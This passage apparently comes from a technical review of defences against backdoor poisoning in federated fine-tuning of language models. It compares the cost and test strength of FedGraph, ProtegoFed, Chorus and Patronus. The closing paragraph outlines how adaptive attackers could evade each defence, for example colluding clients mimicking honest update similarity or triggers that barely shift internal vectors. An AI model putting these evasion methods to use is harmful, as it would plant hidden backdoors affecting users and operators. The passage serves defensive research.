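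Clients and the server could compute the similarities with cryptography that reveals only the results. With 50 clients and adapters of 16.8 million numbers, this would require about 20 billion protected multiplications per round and take far longer than the 0.75 seconds FedGraph needs on unprotected data. The server could instead run the defence inside protected hardware that its operator cannot inspect, if the clients trust the hardware.

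The server could also see sums for small groups of clients. With 50 clients in groups of five, it would compare ten sums. Each honest client would have less privacy than in a sum of 50, and a lone attacker's update would still be mixed with four honest ones. If the server found a suspicious group, it would have to discard all five updates.

Tests on the combined model still work under secure aggregation, which doesn't hide that model. The server or any client could search it for triggers. The first Chorus test could also run on the combined model, but Biswas and colleagues used it on individual adapters, where averaging hasn't diluted the attacker's backdoor. A combined model might pass for many rounds before the backdoor becomes strong enough to detect.

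A client that suspects the server can also protect itself by training the model further on its own examples, which requires no access to anyone's updates. In one case, training on a few hundred examples removed most of a dishonest server's advertisement.

### Costs and adaptive tests compared

| Defence | Access required | Extra computation | Effect on clean performance | Test against an attacker who adapts |
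|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGraph | Every client's update | Rounds about 20% longer | Unclear, because the measurements are implausible | Only fewer attackers, less poison or larger updates |
| ProtegoFed | Each client's own data, and one average per client | About 1% of training time | Accuracy down by less than 1 point on clean data | One attack, which failed even without the defence |
| Chorus | Each neighbour's adapter | 3.0 to 4.1 times the training time | Almost the same loss as a perfect defence | One run against one of its two tests |
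| Patronus | The model's weights and some clean text | 12 to 32 hours for about 30 models | Accuracy down by at most 0.7 points after repair | Main tests use existing attacks that were not designed to evade it |

The evidence is weakest in the right-hand column. A malicious client may know the defence in detail, because honest clients run part of it or the operator publishes it. The client can also practise on its own copy of the model before sending anything. A fair test would let the attacker include the defence's score in its training loss, as with the input filters above, and would measure both how often the defence detects the attack and how well any remaining backdoor works.

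Against FedGraph, several attackers would train together to keep the similarity of their updates within the range they see among honest updates. Against ProtegoFed, the attacker would spread the poison over many triggers and outputs that each work without the defence. Against Chorus, the attacker would vary the refusals and train against both tests at once. Against Patronus, the attacker would plant a trigger that flips one label but barely changes the rest of the model's internal vector.
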